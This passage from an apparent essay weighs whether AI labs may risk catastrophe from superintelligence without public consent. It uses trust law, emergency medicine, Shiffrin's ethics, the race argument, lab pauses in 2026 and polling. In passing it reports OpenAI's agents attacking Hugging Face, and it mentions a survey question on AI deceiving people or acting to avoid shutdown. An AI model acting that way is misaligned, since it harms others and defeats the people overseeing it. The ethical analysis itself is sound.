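A judge can also consent for someone who won't be able to answer for years, even without an emergency. Imagine a man leaves money in trust for his daughter during her life, and then for her children. The family later wants to change the terms to save tax. The adults can agree for themselves, but one grandson is three years old and other grandchildren may not have been born yet. Under the English *Variation of Trusts Act 1958*, a court may approve the change on behalf of children, adults who lack capacity and people not yet born.

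A court can consent to a change in a trust for a child or unborn person only if the change benefits that person, not just the family as a whole. Adults with a definite interest in the trust must decide for themselves, and the court can't overrule one who refuses. The same is true of an adult nephew who would inherit if his aunt died today, even though she may live for another 30 years. Once a judge has approved the new terms, the trustees must follow them, and the beneficiaries can hold them to account if they don't.

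A girl's family might offer her £50,000 now in place of a claim to £200,000 that she would receive only if her uncle died without children. In *Re Cohen's Will Trusts* (1959), the judge held that when the outcome is uncertain, a court should be prepared to take a risk for a child that an adult would be prepared to take. A Canadian judge put the test more fully in *In Re Irving* (1975), asking whether a prudent adult "motivated by intelligent self-interest" would be likely to accept the proposal after sustained consideration.

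This is hypothetical consent, and it closely resembles step 4 of the argument from mission. Here the law lets someone accept a gamble for other people, including the unborn, because a sensible person would accept it, so a lab would struggle to find a better precedent.

But later judges have applied the test cautiously. Solicitors Journal summarizes the principles from *Wright v Gater* (2011), about a child who was to inherit from his father and grandfather. A judge must bring "a fair, cautious and enquiring mind" to the task and find a real benefit, not just an absence of harm. The judge may take only "minor" risks for the child. These are usually risks to money, so a poor bargain leaves the child with a smaller inheritance. No trustee has asked an English court to accept a 10% chance of a child's death under this Act in return for a larger trust fund, and the court would almost certainly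 refuse.

### What the rules have in common

The details differ, but someone who acts for another without asking generally has to show that:

1. Nobody can ask the person in time.
2. Waiting until she can answer would cost her more than acting now.
3. There is no known objection from her, after a reasonable effort to find out.
4. The act is for her.
5. Someone independent can check the decision.

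The trust judge doesn't have to show that waiting would cause a loss, though families often bring these cases because a tax saving won't last until the child is 18. The emergency doctor and the neighbour don't need anyone's approval first, but the patient or the tenant can sue them if they get it wrong. Researchers with an unproven blood substitute need approval from a hospital board and the FDA before they treat anyone.

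How much to check in advance therefore depends on how much time there is and how much is already known. A doctor who has three minutes and a proven treatment can act alone. A lab planning to launch superintelligence would have months of notice and a technology nobody had tried, so its position would be much closer to Northfield's than to the doctor's.

### Asking eight billion people

A lab can argue that it meets the first condition because nobody can practically ask eight billion people. It would have to reach farmers without telephones and people in countries that censor the news, explain a risk that experts barely understand, and repeat all this for each new model. This is a serious difficulty, given that Loyola's staff could get only a handful of people to a meeting about a study that might involve them after a car accident.

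The legal test, however, is whether a particular person can answer. A doctor with 300 conscious patients can't operate on them without consent just because asking them all would take a week. Most adults at risk from AI can understand and answer a question, and companies whose chatbots reach hundreds of millions of people can also put a question to those people. More than 600 million people voted in India's 2024 general election, so asking on that scale is possible.

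PolyHeme's researchers had a better reason than an AI lab does for not getting consent in advance, because they couldn't know which Chicago residents would later be bleeding in an ambulance. A lab already knows who is at risk, because a catastrophe could affect everyone.

Among eight billion people, someone would always refuse, which is why Häggström prefers elections to individual vetoes. A lab could cite this as a reason not to ask at all, but it only supports asking in a different way. When medical researchers can't get each patient's consent, they have to consult the community and publish the risks before they start, rather than rely on what an imaginary patient would say.

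Consultation alone wouldn't be enough either. When nobody comes to a public meeting, as happened in Illinois, the organizers learn very little about what the people who stayed home would accept. Patients injured in the street could also have opted out by wearing a bracelet, though this may not always have worked. VUMC's *Opt Out of Trauma Research*, about later studies in Tennessee, warns that a patient might be enrolled anyway if she isn't wearing her bracelet when the ambulance crew treats her. There would be no comparable way to opt out of the launch of superintelligence.

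### Is there time?

Labs might also say that they can't wait for an answer. People are dying in the meantime, and superintelligence might have saved some of them. Rivals are working on the same technology, so a lab that stopped for a two-year public debate could lose any influence over how the technology develops.

The deaths are the better reason, since a two-year delay may remove the only chance of a woman with six months to live. But an emergency waiver covers patients who would lose their chance *because* somebody stopped to get their consent, not everyone who is going to die. If an experimental drug were this woman's only hope, her doctor would still ask her before giving it to her, since she is awake. Superintelligence, unlike a drug, would also expose her neighbours to its dangers.

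The lab might say instead that humanity as a whole is the patient, and that ageing makes ordinary medicine "unsatisfactory". In the dispute over PolyHeme, Kipnis, King and Nelson distinguished a patient in an ambulance, who had almost no other hope, from a patient in hospital, who had an imperfect but effective treatment. A healthy 30-year-old is much more like the hospital patient. Without superintelligence, she can expect another half-century of life, and doctors will probably improve on that. If her situation counted as an emergency, so would everyone else's at all times, and nobody would need consent for anything that might extend life.

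A doctor treating an accident victim has only minutes to act, but the AI labs have had years to ask the public. OpenAI began work in 2015, and in 2023 its leaders publicly called for people around the world to set limits for AI. A surgeon who has known for years that he will operate on a patient can't wait until she is under anaesthetic and then claim there is no time to ask her.

Competition between labs creates urgency, but it doesn't fit the usual idea of an emergency. The injured driver needs blood quickly because she is bleeding, whereas a lab in a race hurries because a rival may act first. If two surgeons each want to try a new operation on a conscious man, neither may start without his consent just because the other is about to. Either may try to protect him from the other, for example by calling security, but may not operate on him to do so. The next section considers whether people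 would be worse off if one lab held back.

In the same way, a lab that believes a reckless rival is about to endanger everyone might have emergency grounds to warn the authorities or publish what it knows. It would need a further argument to show that launching its own system would protect people. Even then, unlike the doctor on the plane, the labs would have helped create the emergency by deciding to compete.

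### Objections, benefits and outside checks

A lab can't say that it knows of no objection, because Häggström has objected in print. A later section covers what the wider public has said when asked. If the lab treats the objectors as a minority that others can outvote, it is relying on a majority's agreement. The German and European rules require people who act for others to try to find out their wishes when they reasonably can, and a lab that never finds out what the majority wants can't excuse itself by saying that no majority has complained.

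A mission to benefit humanity helps most with the requirement that the act be for the person's good. A lab that is sincere about its mission does intend to benefit the people it puts at risk. A profit motive wouldn't disqualify it, since the FDA allowed Northfield's trial even though the company had shareholders. But the English judge must find a benefit for each child whose consent he supplies, and the bioethicists objected to PolyHeme's hospital phase because other people would gain most from it. The grandmother and her twin granddaughters had different interests in an early launch. An average benefit to humanity wouldn't be enough for a judge acting for the twins, just as a benefit to the family wouldn't be enough for a judge varying their trust.

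OpenAI could point to its Foundation's safety committee, which can halt a model's release, as an independent check. The committee is a real safeguard, and hospital review boards aren't fully independent either, since a hospital often appoints its own. But the medical researchers have to satisfy both a review board and the FDA, under published conditions. The committee's mandate is to decide whether a model is safe enough for OpenAI to release, and nobody has authorized it to accept the remaining risk on the public's behalf.

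Pindo Mulla's case shows that such a check needs the essential facts to work. The duty judge was independent and had the legal power to refuse, but gave permission without essential facts about the patient's wishes. Any outside body that judged a launch would depend heavily on the lab for evidence about the danger, so the lab would have to hand over its worst test results as well as its best. A version of the FDA's rule on rejected studies would also help. Under it, if one evaluator refused to approve a model, the lab would have to report the reasons to the government and to anyone else it asked for approval.

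Doctors and researchers also have duties after they act. They must tell the patient what happened, and a patient in a trial can leave as soon as she is well enough to decide. Even a transfusion can stop partway. Malette's daughter told Shulman to stop, and he could have, though he refused. A lab could keep some ability to stop by releasing a system in stages, with a tested way to shut it down and a public decision before each stage. That would make the early stages easier to defend. But the argument from mission is supposed to justify the stage after which nobody could switch the system off, and a person who changed her mind then could not leave.

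## Does it matter that people might be worse off if the lab held back?

Two surgeons who want to try a new operation on a healthy man can leave him alone and he will be fine, but defenders of the labs deny that humanity has such a safe option. Some say that people are already dying of diseases that superintelligence might cure. Others say that if one lab stops, less careful rivals will carry on. Either way, they see the risk as part of a rescue. A firefighter doesn't need the tenant's permission to break down the door of a burning flat, and if a lab is in a similar position, not having the public's consent might matter much less.

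### People who are already dying

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares titled their 2025 book on superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom answers that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies. Some lab leaders have personal reasons to take this argument seriously. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself survived a cancer that doctors couldn't have treated fifty years ago. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

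A rough calculation shows why the argument is hard to dismiss. Bostrom cites 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year. A 1% risk of killing all eight billion people equals 80 million expected deaths. If superintelligence would save everyone who now dies, delaying it by a year and a half to remove that risk would lead to more deaths than it prevented. That assumption is generous, because new medicines take years to reach people and some deaths have nothing to do with medicine. The calculation also compares only total deaths and ignores whether people consented to the risk.

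### Gold from the sky

In *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm* (1999), the philosopher Seana Shiffrin argues that when someone acts without consent, it matters what kind of good he is trying to do. If a woman is unconscious and about to drown, a rescuer may break her arm to get her out of the water, unless he has evidence that she would object. He may not break an unconscious woman's arm to give her a supernormal memory or twenty extra IQ points, even if she would be better off overall. Shiffrin calls goods like these, which don't also remove or prevent a harm, pure benefits. In her view, a pure benefit is at the very least a much weaker justification for harming someone without consent than preventing a greater harm.

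Her best-known example is a rich islander called Wealthy, who wants to give some of his money to the people of a neighbouring island, who are already comfortably off. He can't visit or contact them, so he flies over and drops a hundred cubes of gold, each worth $5 million. He tries not to hit anyone, but one cube breaks the arm of a man called Unlucky. Unlucky keeps the gold and admits he is better off overall, but he isn't sure he would have agreed to the risk if Wealthy had asked. Shiffrin thinks Wealthy owes him compensation for the arm on top of the gold.

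A lab that mainly promises prosperity is in Wealthy's position, except that what it offers could kill everyone. It also lacks his excuse that he couldn't contact the islanders.

Few people would blame Wealthy for a broken arm if the islanders had a fatal infection and he dropped crates of antibiotics instead of gold. So the answer depends in large part on whether an end to disease and old age would be more like the antibiotics or the gold.

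### Is curing old age a rescue?

It seems clear that it matters if the lab's holding back would leave people without a cure for a disease. A doctor who cures a child's leukaemia prevents a terrible harm, and so would a lab whose AI found the cure.

Ageing is harder to classify, because it happens to everyone, and a woman who dies at 90 has missed much less than a girl who dies at nine. But Shiffrin counts death as a harm unless the person rationally wills it, because it forces on them an end they didn't choose. By that standard, a drug that kept the 90-year-old alive would be a rescue too. Doctors already speak of saving a patient's life when they treat a 90-year-old for pneumonia. So Shiffrin's principle supports the labs more than her story about the gold suggests.

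This support is not enough, however, because the rescuer breaks an arm to prevent a death and so does much less harm than he prevents. A failed launch would cause the same harm that the lab wanted to prevent, and sooner. A man with a month to live might still call this a rescue, since a 20% risk of dying tomorrow is small next to what he faces. The case is different for a ten-year-old girl, because researchers have decades to make a launch safer or to find other treatments. Similarly, a lifeguard may not break a woman's arm now to save her from drowning in sixty years, because she has plenty of time to learn to swim.

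A rescuer should also use the least dangerous method that will work. If the lifeguard can reach the woman with a rope, he shouldn't break her arm. A lab would have to show that weaker and safer AI systems couldn't find the same cures in time. It also couldn't count everything it hopes to deliver as a rescue. Amodei also expects faster economic growth, a world of abundance and a renaissance of democracy. Some of this would relieve real suffering, but much of it would be an extra benefit to people who are already comfortable.

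One could object that Shiffrin's principle rules out too much. She developed it in an article about having children. Parents expose a child to pain, illness and eventually death without her consent, and they aren't rescuing her from any harm, because she wouldn't have suffered if they hadn't conceived her. Shiffrin seems unwilling to conclude that having children is always wrong. Singh (2012), in *Furthering the Case for Anti-natalism*, believes that she has made a case for almost that conclusion, and that it is no less compelling than the philosopher David Benatar's more famous one.

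Most people will take this as a reason to weaken the principle, so that a large enough pure benefit can sometimes justify a harm without consent. Even the weaker principle counts against a lab. Parents can't ask a child for consent before they conceive her, and at that point she has no life to lose. But a lab would be endangering people who are already alive and can say whether they consent.

### Healthy people at risk for the sick

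Shiffrin's rescuer breaks the arm of the woman he is saving, but superintelligence would also endanger healthy people for the sake of the sick. Suppose ten of a hundred islanders will die within a month unless Wealthy drops crates of medicine, and the falling crates have a 1% chance of killing each of the other ninety. On average, he will save ten people and kill about one. If he has no way to warn anyone, many people would tell him to go ahead. If the risk is 10%, he will save ten people and kill nine on average. The drop still saves more people than it kills, but a healthy islander can reasonably object to a one in ten chance of being killed to treat an illness she doesn't have.

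A defender could reply that the woman will be ill one day too, and that we let ambulances drive through red lights partly because any of us might need one. But ambulances, like ordinary cars, add only a tiny risk, under rules that voters can change. And if the woman won't need the medicine for decades, she has little reason to want it delivered dangerously now.

Medical researchers need healthy people's consent to experiment on them, even when a disease is killing large numbers of others. In 2021, during the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers in London infected healthy young adult volunteers with the virus to study how the disease develops. The thousands of deaths each day made the study more valuable, but they didn't entitle the researchers to infect anyone without consent.

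### "Someone else will build it anyway"

In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* why he was leaving a charitable funder to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. He thought AI had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's entire future. He also wrote that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on every living human, and that Anthropic had a serious chance of causing the catastrophe or playing an important part in it.

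Carlsmith doesn't think that medical and economic benefits currently justify the risk of developing superintelligence. Unlike Bostrom, whose models often favour only a short delay, he thinks that even an entirely selfish person would probably do better if the labs waited at least a few years and made superintelligence safer. In his view, the "only viable justifications" appeal to the possibility that someone else will build it instead. He adds that people can misuse this argument, for example by saying that others will build it anyway and they want to be part of the action.

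Anthropic has relied on a version of the argument from competition since its founding. The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 describes its strategy as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers who focus on safety should be at the frontier. Its chief executive explains more fully how this is supposed to work in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November. He writes that a careful company could make the overall risk from AI lower than if it didn't exist, because other labs could copy its safety techniques and its good practices would attract staff whom the others wanted. When people accept a job because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

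Amodei calls this a "race to the top" and denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. But it is supposed to have a similar effect on the public, making people safer than they would be without Anthropic in the race.

This argument depends less on people's values than the argument from disease and ageing does. It applies to anyone who prefers a smaller chance of catastrophe to a larger one, even if they don't want to live for 1,400 years or don't trust forecasts about medicine. If the lab lowers that chance for everyone, it also seems to satisfy Shiffrin's principle, since it prevents a greater harm instead of providing a benefit.

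### Choosing between 20%, 18% and 5%

Suppose four labs are racing to build superintelligence, and the overall risk of catastrophe is 18%. If the most careful lab dropped out, the risk would rise to 20%. If all four held back until they had better safety methods, it would fall to 5%. These invented numbers illustrate what people's agreement would and wouldn't cover.

An informed person who could decide only whether the careful lab takes part would choose an 18% risk over a 20% risk. That choice doesn't show that the public would agree to the lab's work, though the lab might say it does. Suppose two guests at a party offer a woman a lift home, and both have been drinking. If she has to go with one of them, she will choose the man who has drunk less, but she would much rather both men handed over their keys and everyone waited for a taxi. She is safer with him than with the other driver, but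 choosing him doesn't show that she accepts being driven by someone who has been drinking.

In the example, the careful lab makes people two percentage points safer than they would be without it, but they are still 13 points worse off than if every lab had held back. Someone can therefore consistently want there to be no race and, if there is one, want the careful lab to take part. A lab that reports only the second preference leaves out the outcome that person likes best.

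Not everyone would rank the options this way. Someone who may not live to see a safer launch, like the twins' grandmother, might prefer 18% today. That is a reason to ask people about all three options.

The difference between 18% and 20% is also hard to measure, because the lab affects the risk in two ways. It might reduce the risk by five points by inventing safety methods that other labs copy, and add three points by making the race faster, which leaves the total at 18%. If it adds six points instead, the total is 21%, and people would be safer without the lab. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead gives a company more influence over others but also speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic's record supports its strategy overall.

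Carlsmith also believes that Anthropic does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He warns that anyone imagining the world without Anthropic should also consider what its staff would be doing instead. Some of them might be making other companies safer. The people who know the most about the lab's effects often own shares in it, which gives them a reason to overestimate its benefits. Carlsmith planned to accept shares too, at least for the time being, and acknowledged in the discussion of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* on the forum LessWrong that they could bias him.

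### When every lab makes the same argument

All four labs in the example can make the argument from competition at once. Each can say that the risk would rise if it alone dropped out, and all four may be right, because each may do some useful safety work that the others wouldn't do. A lab doesn't have to be the most careful one for this to be true. So four honest labs could each make people slightly safer by staying in the race, and together keep the risk at 18% when they could have brought it down to 5%.

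The philosopher G. A. Cohen discussed a related problem in his 1991 lectures, *Incentives, Inequality, and Community*. A kidnapper points out that children should be with their parents, and that he won't return this child unless the parents pay him. He concludes that they should pay. A friend of the family could give them the same advice without embarrassment, but the kidnapper can't, because he is the reason they have to pay to get their child back.

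If the four labs jointly announced that superintelligence was coming anyway, so the public should be glad they were careful, they would be reasoning like the kidnapper. A single lab is in a better position, because its rivals are the ones who would carry on without it. But the rivals say the same about the lab, and its behaviour affects theirs. When a company raises billions of dollars and sells its models successfully, it gives other companies and their investors a reason to hurry. Carlsmith accepts that Anthropic's researchers have helped speed up AI, and mentions Amodei's work on early GPT models.

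A lab's responsibility for the alternatives it cites therefore depends on its conduct. A company that joined a race already under way is less responsible than one that started it, while one that fought legal limits on AI would be more responsible, because it would be helping to keep the 5% option unavailable. Dave Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes what companies find profitable. He blames the present danger on a few lightly regulated companies racing for customers and investors. He also notes that Anthropic, whose chief executive had just called for a slower pace, was winning that race.

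### What one lab can do alone

A single lab can't choose the 5% risk, though. If it drops out, the others continue and the risk is 20%, which is worse for everyone. Similarly, if the man who has drunk less hands over his keys and no taxi comes, the woman goes home with the driver who has drunk more. It would be unfair to blame the first man for not providing a safer option that he didn't have.

The labs' situation resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each participant does better by competing whatever the others do, but all would do better if nobody competed. Some decision theorists think you should follow the policy you would want everyone who reasons as you do to follow. In a race between similar labs, that might mean dropping out. Carlsmith replies that some of Anthropic's competitors seem determined to press ahead whatever anyone else does. They don't make decisions the way Anthropic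 does, so Anthropic can't expect them to hold back if it does.

One reader in the LessWrong discussion quoted Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was speaking only for himself, on when he would stop if he ran an AI company. Karnofsky said he would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If it was unclear whether the AI was dangerous, he would first want to know what a pause could achieve. It might persuade governments to pass strict laws or other labs to stop too, or people might laugh at the "crazy safety doomers" and continue the race.

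Karnofsky is right that a lab should consider what its pause would achieve. But a lab that continues because it can't get everyone to 5% by itself should at least do what it can to make 5% possible. It could promise to stop if the others stop, and let outsiders check that it keeps the promise. If all four labs made that promise, none would have to stop first. It could also support laws that would bind both it and its competitors.

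Carlsmith supports worldwide restraint of this kind until people know far better how to build superintelligence safely. The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban until experts broadly agree that superintelligence is safe and the public strongly supports building it. When a LessWrong reader asked Carlsmith why he hadn't signed, he said it was mostly because of the second condition. He wanted to think more about what public support an otherwise safe technology should need. So someone can think that everyone should hold back and still be unsure how much the public's agreement matters once the danger has gone.

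### Restraint in 2026

Anthropic's own promises became more dependent on its rivals. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company must add as its models become more dangerous, and earlier versions committed it to pause if it couldn't provide them. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, Anthropic's first pledge to slow down also applied only if every rival did the same. The blogger had dismissed that pledge in June, arguing that Anthropic would never have to keep it because one of its rivals would never slow down.

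Other calls for restraint followed, including an open letter in July, *Pacing the Frontier*. In August, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks. In September it paused training of its most capable models. That month Amodei proposed that the whole industry slow down in three steps. First, labs would give independent evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did.

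Amodei also wrote that an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities would give society more time for public debate and, if labs used the time well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He gave no percentages, but this is close to saying that something like the 5% option exists. He warned that some kinds of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him urging companies to set standards together voluntarily in the meantime, but also arguing that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies.

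The response to the Anthropic CEO's call for a slowdown was mixed. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman promised OpenAI would accept independent evaluators too. Musk endorsed the call but thought research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, adds that Hassabis also supported the call, but President Trump rejected a slowdown and China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The US and China have since agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but doesn't slow AI development.

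Altman's promise is some evidence that one lab's restraint can influence another's, but labs may not keep their promises. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed both companies' commitments, but reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

On 30 November Amodei announced further steps, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models. It would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and that it had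 let staff find and fix more than 18,000 security problems.

Outsiders can't easily check the delay, because only Anthropic knows when it originally planned to start. But Tech Trenches notes that the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The blogger therefore believes something really was delayed, but points out that Anthropic kept releasing products that autumn.

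Anthropic's delay in releasing its Mythos model counts against any claim that a lab can't hold back at all. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei said in October that Anthropic had withheld the model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. Anthropic was still one of the strongest companies in the industry, and Karpf judged in September that it was ahead.

They give much less reason to expect that one lab's restraint will stop the race. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's plan, reports that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. It also says that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is less than an eighth of the shortest period he thinks would greatly reduce the danger, though it may be substantial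 for Anthropic. Labs have held back for weeks or months, but nobody has yet shown how to get all of them to hold back for a year.

It is also unclear whether Amodei would want them to stop if they could. He favours a slower pace, but calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Zvi wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all the relevant parties, and suspects he would say no. Amodei opposes a pause because authoritarian states might build AI first, because AI has great benefits, and because he believes people can build it safely. If the authoritarian states paused too, only the last two reasons would remain. He would then be defending the gamble on its own merits, and could no longer tell a healthy person who objected that someone else would take it anyway.

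## Has the public been asked, and what has it said?

Nobody knows how many people would object to the risk, because no government or lab has put it to a vote. But pollsters have asked thousands of people whether they want more powerful AI, how quickly and on what terms. A lab that relies on what people would agree to should at least look at these polls.

### What the polls show

The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) has the most detailed results. The institute, a nonprofit, organized the Statement on Superintelligence, so it has a side in the debate. The firm Bryson Gillette conducted the poll, questioning 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. It told them that "superhuman AI" means systems that significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks. It also told them that supporters expect enormous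 benefits and critics warn of extreme risks.

Of those adults, 30% thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. Another 34% wanted confirmation first that people can control it and make it safe, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. (The institute gives money to Transformer's publisher.) They were a little less wary of "expert-level" AI, which would match skilled professionals at a wide range of tasks, with 17% saying never and 40% saying only once it was safe.

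The Future of Life Institute's summary for the public, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), claims that only 5% support "the status quo of fast, unregulated development". This oversells the number, which covers only people who wanted companies to develop the technology as quickly as possible. Others would leave it to normal business processes, and they seem fairly content with the status quo too. For superhuman AI, the two groups together make up 16%, about three times the advertised figure but still a small minority.

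Three other American surveys, run by people with less at stake, gave similar results. The polling company Verasight asked about a pause, until stronger regulations are in place, on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks (*A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, 2025). Pew Research Center, which takes no position on policy, published *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The least formal is *My hobby running deranged surveys*, a LessWrong post whose author paid for online polls of 200 to 500 people each out of curiosity and didn't name the company that ran them.

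| Survey | Question | More cautious answer | Less cautious answer | Unsure or in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2,000 adults, autumn 2025 | Should companies develop superhuman AI? | 64% (never, or only once safe) | 16% | 20% |
| Verasight, 1,509 adults, summer 2025 | Should there be a temporary pause? | 67% (yes) | 16% | 17% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | How fast is AI advancing? | 63% (too quickly) | 21% | 16% |
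| *My hobby running deranged surveys* | Is building superintelligent AI a good idea? | 75% (a bad idea) | 6% | 19% |

The questions differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Pew asked about AI in general, and someone could call its progress too fast because of job losses or fake videos. But the cautious answer led by about three to one or more on every question, and only 2% of Pew's respondents thought AI was advancing too slowly.

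Public opinion of AI also seems to be getting more negative. In a 2026 poll by Bentley University and Gallup, nearly four in ten US adults said that AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, and only 27% trusted businesses to use it responsibly (Semafor, *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*). Gallup (2026) reports that attitudes had improved for two years before this, and that young adults' views have worsened the most.

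Polls don't show that Americans want to abolish AI. When the AI Policy Institute (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June, most preferred measures for deploying AI safely to either a ban or leaving the companies alone. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 49.5% rejected the view that creating AI is wrong whatever the benefits. The university paid for that survey with money from its alumni research foundation, the John Templeton Foundation and the Morgridge Institute for Research. Neither poll supports the prediction in Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, a furious essay about the labs' failure to ask anyone, that voters would probably end the whole enterprise.

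Even in the Future of Life Institute's poll, 83% thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI. In a 2025 Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead in technology, Americans favoured both national progress in AI and independent safety tests. Most people seem to want the benefits of AI but dislike how the companies are pursuing them.

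Much less is known about the rest of the world. A 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries found that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life, compared with only 16% of South Koreans. It didn't cover superintelligence. The surveys that come closest to addressing the risk itself are American or Australian, and those two countries have less than 5% of the world's population. An Indian farmer might be more willing than an American office worker to take a risk for better medicine, which would give the lab a reason to ask him.

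### How much risk would people accept?

Whether people want superhuman AI is a slightly different question from what chance of disaster they would accept to get it. Researchers in Australia asked 933 Australians something close to the second question. Michael Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland who helped run the survey, describes it in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (2026) and uses the results to argue for stricter regulation.

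About half the respondents wouldn't accept even a 1% catastrophic risk in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years. Four in five would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support a delay of 50 years.

Noetel's article doesn't give the question's exact wording, which matters because "catastrophic" could mean anything from a terrible epidemic to extinction. The other half of the sample either would accept a 1% risk or weren't sure, so a defender of the labs could fairly call the public divided. But the forecasters Noetel cites put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at between 2% and 12%, and the lab leaders' own estimates are mostly higher, so people who would accept a 1% risk haven't agreed to risks as high as these.

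Bostrom's simplest model doesn't easily explain the half who refused. In that model, someone with 40 years left should accept a risk of up to 33% to gain 20 more. Someone who turned down a 1% risk would have to think that 60 years of life are only about 1% better than 40, and hardly anyone thinks that. The respondents may have been thinking of their children or of the human race, or they may not have believed that the benefits would arrive. The support for a 50-year delay suggests the same, because most adults who favour it wouldn't live to see what came afterwards.

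People's answers about immortality fit this explanation too. *My hobby running deranged surveys*, a LessWrong post, reports that 66% of its American respondents would choose to live forever in perfect health and youth if they could still change their minds. That supports Bostrom, since it means that most people would like the benefit. But wanting to live forever doesn't commit people to pursuing it whatever the risk. Three-quarters of respondents called building superintelligent AI a bad idea, and only 35% thought that greatly extending healthy life should be a top priority for humanity.

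A percentage also means little until people know what it covers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has suggested the term "Faust parameter" for the highest risk of extinction that a person would accept in return for continued AI development, and puts his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a number to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, the chance of surviving 35 releases would be slightly less than one half. So a lab that got the public to agree to "2%" would have to say whether that was the risk from GPT-7 alone or from all development up to superintelligence.

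### Are the answers worth anything?

A defender of the labs can say that people know little about superintelligence and that their answers change with the wording. Australian polls show how much wording can matter. The Lowy Institute, a think tank, found that 64% of Australians think the risks of AI outweigh its benefits. The Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) puts the figure at 46%, although the campaign had more reason to want a high number. Nearly everyone in the Lowy Institute's survey took one side or the other, so the campaign's survey probably offered a middle answer.

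People also agree with contradictory statements. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, heavily regulated development was the most popular approach among people who work on AI, but 52% of them also supported unrestricted development, so at least some must have supported both. 23% of all adults called the potential extinction of humanity a *bad* reason not to develop superhuman AI. A few may believe that, but others may have misread the double negative or meant that extinction would be bad.

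People may also oppose powerful AI for reasons that have little to do with catastrophe. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people and found that messages about existential risk did worst with every demographic group, while messages about threats to jobs and children did best. The study was designed to find messages that would mobilize people, rather than to measure what they believed. Still, an accountant who opposes superhuman AI because it threatens her job hasn't said what risk of death she would accept. Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) reports that only a quarter of 3,543 Australians thought AI posed a risk of human extinction within 20 years.

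GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* likewise notes, in its review of earlier polls, that results vary between surveys and that many people have mixed feelings. So the exact percentages deserve little trust, but the general direction deserves more, because pollsters with different sponsors, samples and questions have all found few people in favour of going faster. Changing the wording hasn't produced a majority either. On LessWrong, describing the technology as "recursively self improving" instead of superintelligent raised support from 6% to 12%.

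It is unclear whether better-informed people would be keener on AI development. Bryson Gillette tested respondents on what current AI can do. Among the quarter who scored highest, 79% thought potential extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of the lowest scorers. The institute presents this as evidence that knowledge leads to concern, but the test was partly about whether AI can already deceive people or act to avoid a shutdown, and people who believe it can are bound to be more worried. Daily users and people who called themselves experts were more open to unrestricted development, though their interest in the technology might explain that just as well as their knowledge.

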